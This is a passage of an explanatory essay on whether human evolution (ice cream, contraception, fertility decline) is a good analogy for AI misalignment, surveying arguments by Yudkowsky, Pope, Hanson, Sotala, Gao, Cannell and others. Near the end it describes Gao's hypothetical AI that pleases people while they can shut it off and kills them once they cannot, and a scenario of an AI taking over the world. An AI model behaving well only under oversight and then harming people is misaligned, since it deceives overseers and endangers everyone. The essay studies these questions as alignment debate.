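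Other differences between the two foods are easier to explain. Cream is tiny drops of fat dispersed in water, which makes it easier to digest in quantity than a bowl of pure fat. Raw meat and fat from a wild animal can carry parasites, and people tend to find such food disgusting until they trust it. People who trust their supplier enjoy sushi in Japan and raw minced pork in Germany. People also don't always prefer richer food. The reader who corrected Yudkowsky mentioned an experiment in which the best-liked ice cream contained about 15 per cent sugar and 15 per cent fat, far below what a rule like f implies.

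Foragers faced parasites and indigestion too, so selection did act on these parts of human taste. Aliens who had studied evolution closely should therefore not have predicted a taste for *raw* fat, or for fat by the bowlful. Some of their error comes from a crude model of what selection favoured. A careful alien who knew the whole history would go wrong only on qualities that ancestral foods never varied in, such as being frozen and creamy. Even then, the alien could learn more by examining human nerves or giving a person some ice cream.

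### Divergence, surprise and harm

People use the ice cream example to support three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that preferences diverge from the selection criterion, that the particular divergence is hard to foresee, and that it does harm.

Sucralose, which has no calories, and contraception are clearer evidence of divergence than ice cream. Ice cream has calories, so a hungry forager would have benefited from eating it. Yudkowsky believes that overeating reduces people's fitness today, but their preference for ice cream over honeyed fat doesn't show this, since honeyed fat has more calories.

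The bear fat version mainly shows that someone can know what evolution selected for, and even the main cravings that resulted, and still fail to predict which food people will choose. The worked example explains how this can happen, but not how often it does or how far wrong a good forecaster would be.

A liking for ice cream does people little harm by their own standards. It is a failure only by the standard of fitness, which nobody was trying to promote. In AI training, humans take the place of natural selection, but unlike natural selection, they can be harmed if a system's preferences diverge from what they wanted. The extent of the harm depends on what the system prefers and how much power it has.

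A preference can also be surprising without being harmful, as when a host cannot guess which dessert a guest will choose. Opioids, by contrast, do enormous harm, but their attraction is easy to explain because they act on the brain's own signalling system. Even if nobody can predict what an AI will want, ice cream provides no evidence for the further premise that most of the possibilities would be bad for people.

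### A tasting

In November 2025, a blogger tested the aliens' recipe and described the result in *I ate bear fat, to prove a point*. He had noticed that the thought experiment tacitly assumed bear fat with honey and salt is unpleasant. He thought it might be delicious and unpopular only for practical reasons. He took a jar of bear fat to Inkhaven, a gathering of bloggers, and served it with local honey, flaky salt, bread and crackers. To avoid parasites, he used rendered fat, which is melted and purified, instead of the raw fat Yudkowsky had specified.

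He gave the bear fat snack 6 or 7 out of 10 and ate more. About ten other people came to try it, and six of them rated both the snack and ice cream on the same scale.

| Rater | Bear fat | Ice cream |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 |
| 4 | 7 | 9 |
| 5 | 8 | 6 |
| 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Mean | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Three people preferred ice cream, two preferred bear fat and one liked them equally. Six people are too few to show much. Even if they had been a random sample, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the average difference in ratings would run from 2.2 points in favour of ice cream to 2.2 points in favour of bear fat.

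The raters were not a random sample, as the blogger pointed out. They had chosen to try bear fat and stayed to fill in a survey about it. Some may have enjoyed the novelty and would not choose the snack if it were common. They were also comparing a food they had just tasted with their memory of ice cream, and they may have been remembering ordinary ice cream, while the blogger had used fancy ingredients in his snack. An hour later he ate a mass-produced ice cream sandwich and found it perhaps worse than the bear fat, but he thought the handmade ice cream from his local shop was much better than either.

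Yudkowsky responded that he wished he had been there to taste it. His first guess was that some of his admirers were so determined to prove him wrong that they said it tasted better, even though it had never been a wide commercial success, or that they hadn't liked ice cream much to begin with. The blogger replied that the people who liked it most had seemed sincere and had gone back for more.

If the aliens predicted that people would enjoy bear fat with honey and salt, the tasting suggests they were right, at least about some people. But if they predicted that it would become a major human treat, they were wrong regardless of how the six tasters voted. Damon Pourtahmaseb-Sasi, commenting on *I ate bear fat, to prove a point*, had always read Yudkowsky the second way, as saying that the aliens made a reasonable guess but were wrong about what people would make for themselves. The blogger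 largely agrees. He thinks the argument keeps some merit, since ice cream is what people mass-produce, but that the aliens may have known a little more about humans than Yudkowsky gave them credit for.

### Supply

Taste is only part of the explanation for what people buy. Bears are dangerous, breed slowly and are hard to keep behind a fence. They also eat some meat, which makes them expensive to feed, because roughly nine-tenths of the food energy is lost each time one animal eats another. A cow eats grass and can be milked for years. Even if people had liked bear fat more than any other food, their shops might still have sold dairy ice cream.

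This explains why nobody sells *bear* fat, but not why ice cream is more popular than similar mixtures made with lard or beef tallow. Lard and tallow are cheap, and honey and salt are easy to get. People do eat similar foods. Maple-glazed bacon is popular, and people in the Arctic make a whipped treat called akutaq, sometimes known as Eskimo ice cream. But most supermarkets have a whole freezer of ice cream and don't sell honeyed lard. Habit and marketing may explain some of this difference. A fairer test, which readers of the post proposed in several forms, would let members of the public taste a little of each food and then choose a full helping of one.

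The supply explanation also creates a problem for Yudkowsky's use of the example. He expects an AI's behaviour to match its training while its options are limited and to become strange once it has the power to get what it really wants. But if people prefer bear fat and eat ice cream only because bears are hard to farm, greater power over nature would bring them *closer* to what the aliens predicted. A defender can answer that people with such power would not stop at bear fat. They could design foods that no animal or plant produces, or alter their own taste buds, and it is hard to say what they would eat then. That may well be true, but it is a conjecture about the future, and the history of ice cream would no longer be evidence for it.

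### Predicting the category

Another objection is that the aliens predicted fairly well, since they expected humans to like something sweet, fatty and salty, and humans do. Falk Lieder made a general version of this objection in January 2026, in a comment on a repost of *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), the economist Robin Hanson's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Lieder argues that human preferences for ice cream, sucralose and sex with contraception were all predictable as likely results of selection under constraints.

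He reasons that any agent with limited resources needs detectors that tell it when it has achieved something useful, such as finding food. A detector can check only a few features, and only with limited precision. Selection or training will make it precise about the distinctions that mattered in the past and imprecise about the rest. He concludes that a new stimulus will trigger the detector if it resembles the old ones in the features being checked, whether or not it brings the old benefit. Sucralose, for example, triggers the detector for sugar.

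Lieder argues that if these failures are predictable, developers should be able to predict many of the corresponding failures in AI. They could then prevent the failures, reduce the damage, or keep systems away from the inputs that would cause them. He compares this last option to banning highly addictive drugs, which imitate the brain's own signals of success.

Erich Grunewald replied that Lieder's account works for ice cream but not for the peacock's tail. He also does not think anyone could have derived poetry, chess, comedy, monasticism or philosophy from first principles, although these are widespread and important parts of human life. Lieder's account might therefore show that failures are very likely without showing what most of them will be, and Grunewald doubts this would give developers much practical guidance.

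In terms of the worked example, Lieder can tell the aliens that k is unknown and that they should be wary of frozen, creamy foods, so they know what to test. He cannot tell them whether k is 70 or −20. With monasticism, the aliens might not even think of the right quality to ask about. A weakness of Grunewald's list is that many of his examples are social practices that developed over centuries of culture, so anyone predicting them would have to forecast a civilisation as well as a mind. An AI acting alone for a week might be easier to predict, but millions of AI systems interacting for years might be just as hard.

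The aliens would also find their task much easier if they could update their prediction as history unfolded. Ice cream is almost impossible to predict from the Pleistocene, but once people keep cattle and grow sugar, a sweet food made from cream is a fairly obvious guess, even thousands of years before ice cream is sold. Critics of the thought experiment conclude that forecasters should predict a short way ahead and check the results instead of trying to predict the whole path in advance. Its defenders suspect hindsight, since everyone who explains why ice cream was inevitable already knows that it became popular. A better test would be to predict a comparable fact that the forecaster does not yet know.

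The main disagreement here is about how precisely developers need to predict what a system will want. If they only need to know that it will want something in the general area of what its training rewarded, then the aliens' success with sugar and fat is encouraging. Yudkowsky and Soares think developers need to know more than that, because an AI that wanted something only resembling human welfare, such as the happiness expressed by the drugged humans in their example, could be as bad for people as one that wanted something unrelated.

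### Pope's objection

Pope accepts that people like ice cream and that selection did not foresee it. He denies that this illustrates a failure relevant to AI alignment. When he wrote his reply, he put the probability of an AI catastrophe at about 5 per cent, and he wanted to show that Yudkowsky's specific arguments for a much higher figure do not work. His method is to spell out how someone comes to like ice cream:

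1. Ancestors who ate food high in sugar, fat and salt tended to reproduce more.
2. Selection therefore favoured reward circuits in the brain that respond to such food.
3. A person today eats ice cream, and these circuits respond.
4. The person becomes more inclined to eat ice cream again.
5. Companies can make money from foods that have this effect, so they develop more of them.

The learning takes place in steps 3 and 4, within one person's life. The person gets a reward for doing something and then does it more often, which is what reward is supposed to achieve. Pope therefore puts "misgeneralized" in quotation marks when he applies the word to ice cream. His lesson for AI is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions", since without the reward in step 3 the person would not acquire the preference.

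Pope also thinks that the usual telling confuses two situations. Machine learning developers worry about training a system in one environment and then using that same system in another. But the foragers who hunted gazelles in the Pleistocene died long before ice cream existed, and the people who eat it today grew up with it. He compares the two groups to systems from separate training runs that rewarded different things, so their different tastes are unsurprising. Two systems trained on different data will usually differ more than one system does when it moves between environments. Treating human history as one long training run therefore, he argues, makes AI look less predictable than it is.

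Pope's critics replied that nobody knows how to reliably avoid rewarding bad actions. The advice seems to assume that developers already have a correct measure of good and bad, which would mean they had solved much of the problem before training started. Pope answered that he was only denying that ice cream illustrates the kind of failure Yudkowsky has in mind, not proposing a solution. He had already conceded that the advice is hard to follow, because developers often use a learned reward function whose exact shape they do not know.

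Other critics argued that Pope was looking for the failure in the wrong place. Pope is right that a person who enjoys ice cream has not generalised badly from their own rewards. An example of that would be a person who learned to enjoy licking cold things and then put their tongue on a frozen metal pole. But the claim about evolution is that the *reward circuits* generalised badly. Selection fitted them to fruit, honey and meat, and they now respond strongly to ice cream, which played no part in fitting them. If people's basic values come from these circuits, a divergence matters most there.

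This reply restores part of the example's relevance, though for a narrower class of cases. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers commonly train a second network, a reward model, to predict which outputs people will prefer, and use its scores to train the main system. The reward model learns from a limited set of human judgements, just as evolution shaped human reward circuits around a limited set of ancestral foods. Its scores can match people's judgements on every example in that set and still be high for a new kind of output that people would dislike. The main system would then learn to produce that output in the same way that a person learns to seek out ice cream.

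However, such a system would have learned exactly what it was rewarded for. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, this is a failure of outer alignment, and one of Pope's critics agreed that it is not a failure of inner alignment. Ice cream is therefore a poor illustration of the book's claim that developers don't get what they train for. Pope also points out that in most of the scenarios that worry alignment researchers, a system behaves well throughout training and badly afterwards. A system that acquired a bad habit the way people acquire a taste for ice cream would show it during training, because it could acquire the habit only by being rewarded for it, and developers would at least have a chance to notice.

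Developers might lose that chance if a system kept learning after its release. They would have chosen the mechanism that assigns rewards but would not be there to judge each one, which one critic considers a close match to the position of natural selection. Another reader suggested freezing the system while it is in use, recording any unexpected situations, and retraining it later under supervision. That would work as long as companies were willing to do without learning during use.

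### Hanson's objection

Hanson accepts the comparison between evolution and training for the sake of argument, but objects that the step from unpredictable wants to human extinction would apply to our descendants as much as to AI. Natural selection and culture will change our descendants too, and we cannot predict what they will want. In time they will also be far more powerful than we are. By the same argument, they would kill anyone weaker than themselves, their lives would contain little of value, and we should prevent them from ever existing. Hanson considers this conclusion absurd.

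Some people reply to Hanson that AI may change faster than descendants would. He answers that human values can also change quickly through culture, and that the number of years matters less than how much the creatures experience in that time. Others say human desires are harder to reshape than an AI's. Hanson sees much less difference, because he thinks culture makes people very malleable. He suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares regard culture as minor compared with DNA, and that this is why they don't worry about descendants.

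An unsigned response on Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, compares values to an engine. Most ways of banging iron together do not produce a working engine, and random changes to a working design will ruin it, but knowledgeable and well-intentioned engineers can improve it. On this view, good things last because creatures who care about them deliberately make others who care about them too. The response therefore accepts part of Hanson's conclusion, since human values would also be in danger if they drifted with nobody looking after them.

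Human children inherit roughly the same sense of taste as their parents, including the value of k in the worked example. People can therefore predict that children will probably enjoy the ice cream their parents enjoyed, without knowing k or understanding what selection favoured. An AI does not inherit human reward circuits, so people cannot predict its preferences from their own in the same way. It does learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which may give it something similar. This is one reason critics such as Pope expect AI to be more humanlike than Yudkowsky does. The reply to Hanson also weakens over longer periods, as descendants change their genes or replace parts of their brains.

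Hanson's remaining doubts are about how strongly Yudkowsky and Soares state their case. He questions whether we can really infer "nothing at all" about later wants from past training, though in his own summary of their argument we can infer "little". He quotes a cautious claim from the book, that the link between training and later wants is complicated and "possibly not predictable in principle", and a sweeping one, that an AI's mature preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". The thought experiment lends some support to the cautious claim but cannot support the sweeping one, because the aliens knew about sugar and fat and their prediction came fairly close.

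He also doubts that people can influence an AI only at the start. They might instead spend a long time watching what AI systems do and rewarding the behaviour they like. The aliens had no such opportunity, since they made a single prediction and never gave anyone food to try.

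## Objection: fitness was never one fixed goal, and humans still pursue what was selected

Yudkowsky calls fitness a "very exact, very simple loss function", and implies that humans ended up pursuing something other than the one thing natural selection trained them for. Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI and psychology, disputed this in 2023. He argues that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, that the favoured traits keep changing, and that people still want most of the things their ancestors evolved to want, including children. If he is right, human history gives little reason to expect an AI to abandon the purpose of its training, and perhaps a weak reason to expect it to keep that purpose.

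### Fitness as a measure of selection

Sotala imagines breeding peppered moths and favouring the light ones because he likes them. For simplicity, a single gene with a light allele and a dark allele sets their colour, and each moth carries two copies. He starts with 100 moths, and 60 per cent of their alleles are light. He lets all the moths with two light alleles breed, three-quarters of those with one of each, and half of those with two dark alleles. Each breeding moth contributes 100 gametes, reproductive cells that carry one allele each.

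| Alleles | Moths | Breeding moths | Light gametes | Dark gametes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two light | 36 | 36 | 3,600 | 0 |
| One of each | 48 | 36 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Two dark | 16 | 8 | 0 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 5,400 | 2,600 |

The light allele's share rises from 0.60 to 5,400 / 8,000 = 0.675. The original moths carried 120 light alleles and 80 dark ones, so the light allele's fitness is 5,400 / 120 = 45 and the dark allele's is 2,600 / 80 = 32.5.

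Sotala thinks it would be strange to say he had optimised these moths for fitness. He wanted light moths, and the gap between 45 and 32.5 reflects how strongly he favoured them. Whatever he favoured would have had the higher fitness, because fitness only measures the results of his choices.

Suppose his taste reverses in the next generation. He now breeds all the moths with two dark alleles, three-quarters of the mixed ones and half of those with two light alleles. If the moths mated at random, the light allele's fitness is about 29 and the dark allele's is about 42, so the light allele's share falls back to about 0.59. The fitter allele spread in both generations, but the fitter allele changed from light to dark.

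### Why the favoured traits change

The arithmetic is the same when birds do the selecting. Most peppered moths in England used to be light, which hid them from birds. During the Industrial Revolution, soot blackened some cities, and dark moths became more common there. When the pollution fell, light moths took over again. If we describe this process as an optimiser with a preferred colour, we have to say that its preference changed twice.

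Selection does not always raise a population's average fitness. Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, on a common reading, implies that it does, and so seems to give selection a fixed direction. According to the textbooks that Sotala consulted, however, harmful mutations and changing environments continually offset the gains from selection. Selection can itself lower average fitness when it is frequency-dependent, meaning that a trait's fitness depends on how common the trait is.

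One textbook example begins with fruit-bearing bushes. A few evolve trunks and shade their neighbours, which weaken and leave more water and nutrients for the new trees. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bush leaves 10 seedlings among bushes and 3 among trees, while a tree leaves 12 among bushes and 6 among trees. A tree leaves more seedlings than a bush in either setting, so trees replace bushes. Average fitness then falls from 10 to 6, because every plant puts resources into a trunk and none gets much extra light.

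Selection can favor different strains of bacteria in a cycle. A strain that makes both a toxin and its antidote kills its competitors and spreads. Once all the survivors have the antidote, making the toxin wastes energy, so bacteria that make only the antidote do better. After the toxin disappears, making the antidote wastes energy too, and bacteria that make neither do better. Once no bacteria have the antidote, a strain that makes both can spread again.

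Developers who train a system to classify pictures, by contrast, reward correct labels throughout training. Sotala concludes that, to the extent that the comparison with evolution holds at all, an AI should be *more* likely than humans to do what its training rewarded. He would compare training an AI to care about human values with selecting humans to care for their offspring. Selection favoured such care over a very long time, and most parents still provide it.

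### Gao's reply

Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, accepted most of Sotala's facts about evolution but still thought natural selection was a reasonable analogy for inner misalignment. He thinks the breeder differs from nature because a breeder could pick a colour at random and then arrange for moths of that colour to reproduce. In the wild, the surroundings change by chance, and which moths survive and reproduce there determines the favoured colour. Since every switch between light and dark tracks survival and reproduction, Gao finds it fair to say that selection comes closer to optimising those than to optimising any colour.

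Another participant in the discussion made a similar point about fur. Selection favours long fur in cold places and short fur in warm ones, but it favours the rule "long fur if it is cold, otherwise short" everywhere. One could in principle expand fitness into an enormous list of such rules. No animal carries the whole list, because unused genes decay and a brain that could work it all out would use too much energy. On this view, a breeder who tried to select for fitness itself would have got the same mixture of particular traits. Training an AI on human values would likewise produce whatever simple set of dispositions matches those values on the training data. The problem that Yudkowsky's aliens had with ice cream would therefore remain even if the criterion were held constant.

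Gao also pointed out that the target shifts in some AI training, such as that of AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go partly by playing against itself. A tactic might earn reward early in training by beating weak versions of the program, then stop earning it once every version could defend against it. Sotala answered that winning at Go always means holding more territory, however the tactics change. He thought the bacteria were more like a program whose developers rewarded it for winning, then for losing, then for winning again.

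That comparison seems wrong, because making a toxin is a tactic, while leaving more copies corresponds to winning throughout. Sotala's comparison of the learners themselves is stronger. Training pushed all of AlphaGo's tendencies towards winning, whereas selection gave humans many competing motives, some closely connected with having children and others, such as the wish to make art, only distantly. He expects an AI trained for one explicit goal from the beginning to be more reliable. However, current language models fit this description poorly, because developers train them first to predict text and then to do several other things.

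Gao's main argument is that old drives can have new effects, whether or not the criterion changes. He imagines an AI that has always wanted to make tiny metal squiggles. While people can switch it off, it keeps them happy so that it can carry on. Once they can't, the same desire leads it to kill them.

Gao also gives a benign human example, the eradication of smallpox. For most of history nobody could eradicate a disease, so an observer might think the desire to do so appeared from nowhere shortly before smallpox vanished. Gao attributes the achievement to curiosity, altruism and the fear of death, which are very old. These drives are abstract and leave people to work out how to satisfy them, so they can produce very different behaviour when people's options change.

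Sotala replied that people in the distant past would have understood the smallpox story, and that anyone who had lost a child to the disease might have cheered for the doctors. He thinks people would generally be happy with an AI that extended its drives into new situations in such a recognisable way. But the AI in Gao's story also extends its original drive faithfully. Sotala's optimism therefore depends on training also giving the AI drives that people share.

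Sotala and Gao agree on the weak version of the argument. Sotala objects to the strong version, which he found implied in what Yudkowsky and Soares had written. He thinks it requires that selection had one consistent target and that humans then veered far from it. Gao thinks the case for inner misalignment, or even for a sharp left turn, has only ever needed the weak version.

### Whether selection maximises anything

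Biologists and philosophers had been arguing for decades about a related question, whether it is justified to treat organisms as if they were trying to maximise their fitness. The biologist Alan Grafen has tried to justify it. In his formal Darwinism project, he describes mathematically how gene frequencies change and how an agent chooses the best available option, and proves links between the two descriptions. One link is that if every organism already does the best it can for its inclusive fitness, selection has no tendency to change gene frequencies.

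The philosopher Jonathan Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* (2016), argues that neither Grafen's links nor Fisher's theorem establishes a biologically significant principle of maximisation. On the modern reading, Fisher's theorem describes only the part of the change in average fitness that selection would cause if the surroundings stayed the same. In the example of the trees, this part is positive, but the growing shade outweighs it.

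Grafen's links also don't show that every organism in a population will come to maximise its fitness. Sickle-cell disease is a standard counterexample. Where malaria is common, people with one sickle-cell allele and one ordinary allele tend to have the highest fitness. On average, only half the children of two such people have the same combination, and a quarter have the disease. Selection cannot produce a population in which everyone has the fittest combination, because inheritance breaks it up in each generation. Birch suggests looking for maximisation principles that hold under particular conditions, then checking whether those conditions held for the trait in question.

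In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes two ways biologists talk about goals. Some treat an evolved organism as an agent, and some treat selection itself as one, as when they say that Mother Nature chose a design. Okasha is more sympathetic to the first view, provided that the organism's traits work together towards a single end. But genes within one body can conflict, and then the organism lacks the unity that this view assumes.

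This work supports Sotala's complaint that fitness was never a single fixed target. It weakens Gao's argument less, because that argument only requires selection to favour some outcomes over others. The pseudonymous writer TekhneMakre moved to roughly this position in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a 2023 dialogue with Jacob Cannell, a critic of the argument from evolution. He came to think that humans cannot literally be misaligned with evolution, because evolution makes no plans and has no preferences about the distant future. But he still thinks a process can select very strongly for one thing and produce a planner that pursues something else. He calls this "selection-misalignment" and expects it in AI too.

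### DNA or heritable traits

Even people who accept fitness as the criterion disagree about what counts toward it. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that people may care about passing on some of their traits, but doubt that anyone cares about genes specifically. According to *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, this confuses two meanings of "gene". A molecular gene is a stretch of DNA, while a Mendelian gene is a unit of heredity, whatever it is made of.

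Selection generally favours heritable traits rather than the DNA molecules themselves, though there are exceptions such as transposable elements, stretches of DNA that copy themselves within a genome. If selection favoured the molecules, organisms could easily gain fitness by packing spare copies of their DNA into every cell. They generally don't, and human red blood cells discard their nuclei. A parent who wants children like herself therefore wants something much closer to what selection favours than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest.

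*The Evolution Argument Sucks* goes further and counts the common wish for a future full of people like us as a wish to spread our genes. This seems too generous, because selection within a species favours genes that become more common *relative to their alternatives*, and few people who hope for grandchildren also hope that their neighbours will have none. TekhneMakre writes that he feels revulsion at the idea of a humanity made up only of copies of himself, although that outcome would maximise the relative frequency of his genes.

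Evolution's history also doesn't fully settle what counts as fitness. A commenter on Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* points out that evolution so far looks exactly as it would if the criterion were copies in DNA, copies in either DNA or accurate simulations, or copies in any format that works the same way. All three criteria give the same result for every organism that has ever lived. But if people one day copied their minds into computers and stopped making DNA, they could count as a triumph or an extinction depending on the criterion, and biology gives no reason to pick one.

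### Family size before modern contraception

The strong version holds only if humans have departed a long way from fitness, and its defenders usually point to contraception. Sotala replies that people limited their families long before modern methods existed. He cites *The Anthropology of Childhood*, a survey of how different cultures treat children, which describes infanticide among several foraging peoples of South America. The Aché of Paraguay killed about a fifth of their children. The Tapirapé of central Brazil allowed three per family. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, women commonly had several brief affairs before settling with a partner, and often buried the resulting babies at birth. Bugos and McCarthy, who did fieldwork there, recorded infanticide in 54 of 141 births, or 38 per cent.

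A newborn dies if nobody looks after it, so sexual desire alone was never enough to produce surviving descendants. Sotala lists two other things that people want for their own sake: to have children, and to protect and care for them.

Economic circumstances seem to affect how strongly people act on their desire for children. Foragers, who must carry small children from camp to camp and feed them into their teens, tend to have small families, while farmers, who can put children to work early, have large ones. *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment* reports that !Kung mothers in the Kalahari carry each child for longer where predators are common, which delays the next pregnancy. Sotala infers that selection gave people a way of weighing children against other things they value, and that it still works as it always did. He cites Hanson's suggestion that wealth is returning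 modern people to the habits of foragers. If so, small modern families are a response to conditions like those that kept forager families small.

The evidence comes from a few societies that anthropologists could visit, and nobody knows how common infanticide was in the Pleistocene. A critic of Sotala's objected that infanticide is a terrible substitute for contraception, because the mother has already gone through a dangerous pregnancy that used a lot of her energy. Gao adds that taboos against infanticide are evidence against Sotala's argument.

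These cases are also difficult to use in defense of continuity. An Ayoreo woman who gave up a baby with no father to help feed it might have raised more children over her lifetime as a result. Killing a child, horrible as it is, can therefore be consistent with fitness. If restraint gave foragers more descendants but gives modern people fewer, then the same way of weighing things now produces a different result, which is what Gao means by an old drive with a new effect.

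### Small families and later descendants

Fertility has fallen almost everywhere. The United Nations estimated the world rate in 2024 at about 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990. More than half of all countries were below 2.1, roughly the level at which a population replaces itself. South Korea's rate was about 0.75. If that continued, each generation there would be a little over a third the size of the one before.

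The link between wealth and number of children has also reversed. *Internal consistency of demographic assumptions in the shared socioeconomic pathways* reports that in most studies of farming economies, richer families had more children, as one would expect if people turned spare resources into descendants. After industrialisation, richer people had fewer. *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* describes a group of Chilean women past childbearing age who had 2.67 children on average. Women of higher social position had fewer than women of lower position. Foragers had few children because another child was hard to feed and carry. The Chilean result is hard to reconcile with the idea that modern people are behaving the same way, since rich Chileans could feed more children than poor ones.

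A small family might still leave more descendants in later generations, because parents with two children can give each of them more schooling and a larger inheritance. Something like this did happen among poor families in pre-industrial Finland. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* draws on church registers covering three generations in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Landless mothers got diminishing returns from additional births, because a smaller proportion of their children survived and reproduced. Landowning mothers did not face the same diminishing returns.

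Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) tested the idea in a modern society. They followed about 14,000 people born in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, and their descendants, over four generations. The descendants of people with small families did better socially and economically, especially if the family had been well off to begin with, but they were not more numerous. The number of children a person had strongly predicted the number of later descendants, so people who limited their families reduced their fitness.

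In *Sibling Configuration Predicts Individual and Descendant Socioeconomic Success*, Lawson, Makoli and Goodman (2013) found that people in a Swedish cohort who grew up with many siblings tended to do worse at school and earn less, and that the disadvantage extended to their descendants. They also summarise similar findings about wealth from other modern societies. Parents who have fewer children so that each will be more successful are thus responding to a real effect, but it is an effect on socioeconomic success rather than fitness.

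These are observational studies, and four generations is a short time in evolution. A famine or an epidemic might favour the richer lineages enough to change the result. Still, the Swedish finding agrees with what most specialists think. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* reports that behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour serves reproduction, have assumed that behaviour in industrial countries is unlikely to maximise fitness. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* compares several evolutionary explanations of how low fertility began, including two that treat it as a failure to adapt. In one, people never evolved a psychology for choosing the best family size, so contraception could separate sex from reproduction. In the other, parents evolved to invest in their children's skills, and modern labour markets allow them to invest without limit.

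However, low fertility only partly reflects what people want. *Current global status of male reproductive health* lists the cost of housing, long education and exposure to pollutants among the possible causes of low fertility, and the critic who objected to Sotala's infanticide example says that women today have fewer children than they would like. Sotala cites a 2022 survey in which 22 per cent of respondents neither had children nor wanted them, so a large majority had not rejected parenthood. People still want children, but one or two are now usually enough to satisfy that desire.

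### Whether evolution succeeded

Cannell sees the same history as a success. He argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that we should measure success by the number of copies of human genes, and that this number is more than 10,000 times that of a typical great ape species. This is roughly right, since there are about 8 billion people and a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. Human brains became powerful optimisers in their own right, and they spread human genes across the world. Cannell says that if AI did for human goals what human intelligence did for human genes, the result would be as good as anyone has dared to hope.

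Cannell thinks Soares examines one detail of the design and ignores how well the design works. Individuals who consciously calculated their fitness might have done much worse than people with ordinary human motives, because a brain can do so little computation. Many individuals leave no children, which is normal in any species, and selection works through such failures. People have also long known about contraception, and Cannell says that forms of condom are at least 5,000 years old. He adds that some people have always cared openly about their descendants, as the old nobility did about their bloodlines.

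Cannell thinks a real failure would have looked like extinction. If intelligence tended to turn animals away from reproducing, archaeologists might have found the ruins of earlier species that became clever and then died out, but they have found none. Cannell concedes that this evidence is biased, because people could not be here to look if their own ancestors had failed in this way. A commenter on the post offered another explanation, that human-level intelligence may simply be rare. In that case the record contains only one trial, which is little evidence of how often such trials succeed.

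TekhneMakre first objects to using the total number of gene copies as the score. He describes a gene whose carriers reproduce slightly more than other members of the species, although each copy makes everyone reproduce slightly less. This gene will spread until every member has it, even if the species dwindles or dies out. A gene with the opposite effects would disappear, even though it would have made the species more numerous. Selection within a species therefore does not favour a higher total number of copies. Cannell answers that selection also acts between groups and species, and that humans do well by any reasonable measure. TekhneMakre thinks selection within the species did nearly all the work of designing humans.

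His second objection is more important for AI. People invented farming, sanitation and medicine to get food, comfort and longer lives for themselves and those they loved. These inventions made people powerful, and their population grew as a result. Almost any goal would have given them a reason to become powerful, so population growth is poor evidence of which goal they had. Another commenter on Cannell's post observes that cattle outweigh humanity in total body mass, because people farm them. Cattle are even more successful than humans by that measure, but their total mass is poor evidence of what they want.

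TekhneMakre suggests judging what people want by what they do when they can gain fitness with little effort and nothing else depends on it. A man who donates to sperm banks can have dozens or even hundreds of offspring without raising any of them. Not every man could do this, since the banks are selective and many countries limit the number of families per donor, but hardly any try. If men wanted what selection favours, they would compete to donate and even pay to do it.

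Sotala answers that the ancestral environment had no sperm banks, so selection never favoured donating to them. This is true and explains why most men lack the urge, but it also concedes the weak version, because the drives that selection did produce fail to generalise to a new and very easy way of achieving fitness. Cannell replies that a few men want to donate badly enough to do it for little or no pay, and that some have committed crimes to father more children. Such men are rare, which counts against Cannell if the question is what a typical human wants. He thinks that is the wrong question, because a population can serve a goal that most of its members ignore.

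For AI, this last point would be reassuring only if there were many systems. Cannell thinks a large population is more dependable than any one of its members because individual errors partly cancel out. He admits that the comparison breaks down if the first very capable AI quickly takes over the world. That would be like one medieval person gaining control of everything by magic. He puts the chance that such a world would still score reasonably well on fitness at between 50 and 90 per cent. He acknowledges that this would leave a high risk of disaster, but he considers the scenario unlikely.

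The two also disagree about whether predictions about the future count as evidence. TekhneMakre hopes that humanity will eventually stop depending on DNA, and he expects people to score very low on fitness once they have the power to live as they like. Cannell calls this circular, since it uses a forecast of failure as evidence that failure is likely. He is right that a population collapse that hasn't happened proves nothing. But people's present hopes are evidence about their present goals, and many of those hopes have nothing to do with spreading genes. A commenter on Cannell's post expects fertility to recover, because groups that have many children will make up more of each later generation. That could well restore the numbers, but it would do so by replacing people who have few children with different people, without changing what anyone now alive wants.

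### What an anthropologist could have predicted

One reader asked Sotala how his way of describing selection could ever make a false prediction. If people have a trait today, one can always say that selection favoured it, so human behaviour will match "what was selected" whatever people do. To test the claim that human drives have persisted, someone would have to name the drives beforehand.

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who is optimistic about alignment, proposes such a test as a thought experiment. An anthropologist studying humans 100,000 years ago would report that they feel empathy for their friends, look after their children and want revenge on people who harm them, not that they are trying to have as many babies as possible. She might also predict that these tendencies would survive great cultural changes, because they come from reward systems built into the brain. Belrose points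 out that she would have been right. Belrose concludes that people should expect an AI system to have the values it appears to display during training, and needn't worry that it will fail to adopt some abstract criterion behind them.

The anthropologist does better than the aliens who predicted bear fat because her job is easier. The aliens reasoned from what selection favoured to what people would want, while she observes what people already seem to want. AI developers can observe their systems in the same way, and her success is relevant to them to that extent. But she is imaginary, and Belrose chose her three predictions knowing how history turned out. A real anthropologist might have listed respect for elders or fear of strangers with equal confidence, with no way of knowing which would last.

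Her predictions are also very general. She could predict that people would go on loving their children, and they have. She could not have predicted that a rich, well-fed population would choose to have fewer than one child each, because she had never seen people in such conditions. Revenge has persisted too, but an angry man in her day could throw a spear, and a few angry men today could start a nuclear war. She would be right about the motive but could tell us almost nothing about the damage. Gao's imaginary AI would be even harder to predict, because it behaves well for as long as people can switch it off. An anthropologist who watched it during that time would report that it likes to make people happy.

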